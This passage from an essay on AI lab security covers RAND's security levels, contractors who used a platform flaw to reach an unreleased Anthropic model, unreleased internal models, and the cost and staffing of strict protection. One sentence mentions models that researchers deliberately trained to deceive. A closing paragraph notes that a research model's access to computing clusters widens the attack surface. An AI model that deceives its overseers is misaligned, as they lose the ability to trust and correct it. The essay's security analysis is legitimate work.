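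In another case, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a platform to get an access key. For about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models and not publicly available. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and closed the route the same day. The contractors never reached the weights, but they gained access to the model through a supplier, which is one of the routes on RAND's list.

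Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing all this. It looks worse than its competitors partly because it discloses more, and critics can quote its explicit admission that states are out of scope.

### Other developers

There is much less public evidence about anyone else. Google DeepMind's policy sets SL2 with additions as its standard for dangerous models, but a policy target doesn't show what protection a company actually has. Google has defended itself against states for many years, so its real security may be better than its stated minimum. In 2024 Gladstone AI interviewed insiders from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, and told The Washington Times (2024) that some of the security assessments it found were "totally untethered to reality". It refused to name the companies, to protect its sources.

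No comparable public rating covers Meta, xAI or the leading Chinese developers, so the public debate about lab security is mostly about two companies. Even companies that publish their weights may have unreleased models and training methods that others would like to steal. A company's silence isn't evidence of weak security, since the best-protected company might have good reasons to say nothing.

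### Is SL5 worth pursuing?

Sceptics can point out that no AI company today can resist even a routine state operation, which makes a plan to resist the strongest states' best efforts look unrealistic. Some of RAND's experts doubted in 2024 that any system could do this, and the new draft does not resolve how to vet staff, screen data or handle links between buildings.

This is a good reason not to promise that SL5 would work, but a weaker reason not to try, because the same measures would stop many lesser attacks. If a company forces a state to mount a top-priority operation instead of a routine one, the state has to decide whether the company's model matters more than its other possible targets.

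#### What theft gains when open models are close behind

Others argue that theft hardly matters if anyone can download a model less than a year behind the best. The commentator at ai.rud.is went further, remarking in passing that GLM 5.3, which Anthropic's safeguards don't restrict, was already as capable as Mythos 5. If that opinion is right, a hacker would gain very little by stealing Mythos 5.

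This limits what security can achieve, but it also makes the defender's job easier, because a company only has to keep a model secret until a published one catches up. For example, if an attacker has a 10 per cent chance each month of stealing a model that will stay ahead for six months, the chance that it remains secret for all six is 53 per cent. If better security cuts the monthly chance of theft to 2 per cent, that rises to 89 per cent. Over three years, even the better security would keep the model secret only 48 per cent of the time.

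The months gained by keeping a model secret are much less useful if nobody prepares for the day when others have it. Anthropic held back Mythos 5 because tests showed a large advance in hacking ability, and started Project Glasswing, in which selected organizations use its models to find and fix flaws in critical software. A thief with the weights could have begun looking for the same flaws before the defenders had fixed them.

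#### Models that nobody has released

The comparison with published models also leaves out models that companies don't release. In August 2026 Anthropic revealed that it had a model, called Model 2, that was more capable than Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). It intends to use Model 2 only inside the company.

By one general measure, Model 2 is only about a month of progress ahead. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suspects this is an underestimate. On a test of how well a model could replace Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. A rival AI company would care much more about the research test than the general measure, because a model that is good at AI research can help it make the next model.

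Companies also keep versions that are dangerous for other reasons. attacksurfaceai lists models without safeguards for staff to use in testing, models that researchers have deliberately trained to deceive, and models with extra hacking skills for trusted customers. A thief would not have to remove the safeguards from one of these.

Discoveries that models make are also a target. On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that unpublished findings by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects much of the world's data, Faisal reports. Foreign governments are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. A method for breaking encryption is an idea that may fit on a few pages, so a company holding one would need to apply RAND's security levels for insights as well as those for weights.

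#### The price

For the largest companies, money is probably a smaller obstacle than time and staff, which are harder to replace. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and OpenAI at $852 billion in March. Many AI researchers could get a well-paid job elsewhere, so a company that asked them to live on site, give up remote work and get approval for travel might lose the people whose ideas it wanted to protect. attacksurfaceai suggests asking staff in advance what they would accept, and warns that plans that ignore this will only cause more delay.

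Smaller developers would also have more trouble paying for this security. In a separate study of how the government might improve AI security, RAND warned that overly strict requirements could limit innovation, create barriers for small firms and harm American competitiveness. It also noted that companies under competitive pressure might not do enough voluntarily. A rule that applied only to models above a high capability threshold would spare most small firms and partly address the worry that careful developers fall behind careless ones.

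The case for preparing for SL5 is stronger than the case for running everything at that level now. A company that builds a new data centre has to choose its walls, chips and power supply anyway, and can't easily change them later. Preparing for SL5 may waste some money on shielding if the company never needs it, but a company that needs SL5 and hasn't prepared may have to wait years for a suitable building.

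The six-month switch is the weakest part of that plan. A company that waited until its model could automate research would leave the model exposed for half a year, which might be most of the company's lead. It would also have to vet hundreds of people in that time and persuade them to accept conditions they had never worked under. For the switch to be useful, the company would have to decide on it well before it had such a model, when the need is hardest to prove.

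A more modest proposal from attacksurfaceai avoids some of this. Companies would start by bringing their riskiest internal models up to SL4, the level meant to protect against routine state operations, while the rest of the company carried on as before. These models are easier to isolate because they have few users and no public customers. A company could also learn how strict security affects its work before applying the same rules to everyone.

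This requires the company to know which models it has. Researchers make many small variants for a single experiment, and some are never tested for dangerous capabilities. The essay therefore calls for an automatic check of every internal model, including what it can do, which systems it can reach and what a thief could do with it. The most capable models would be the hardest to isolate, because staff most want to use them. A model that does AI research is valuable largely because it can write code, start experiments and reach the company's computing clusters, and each connection it needs for this gives an attacker another way in.
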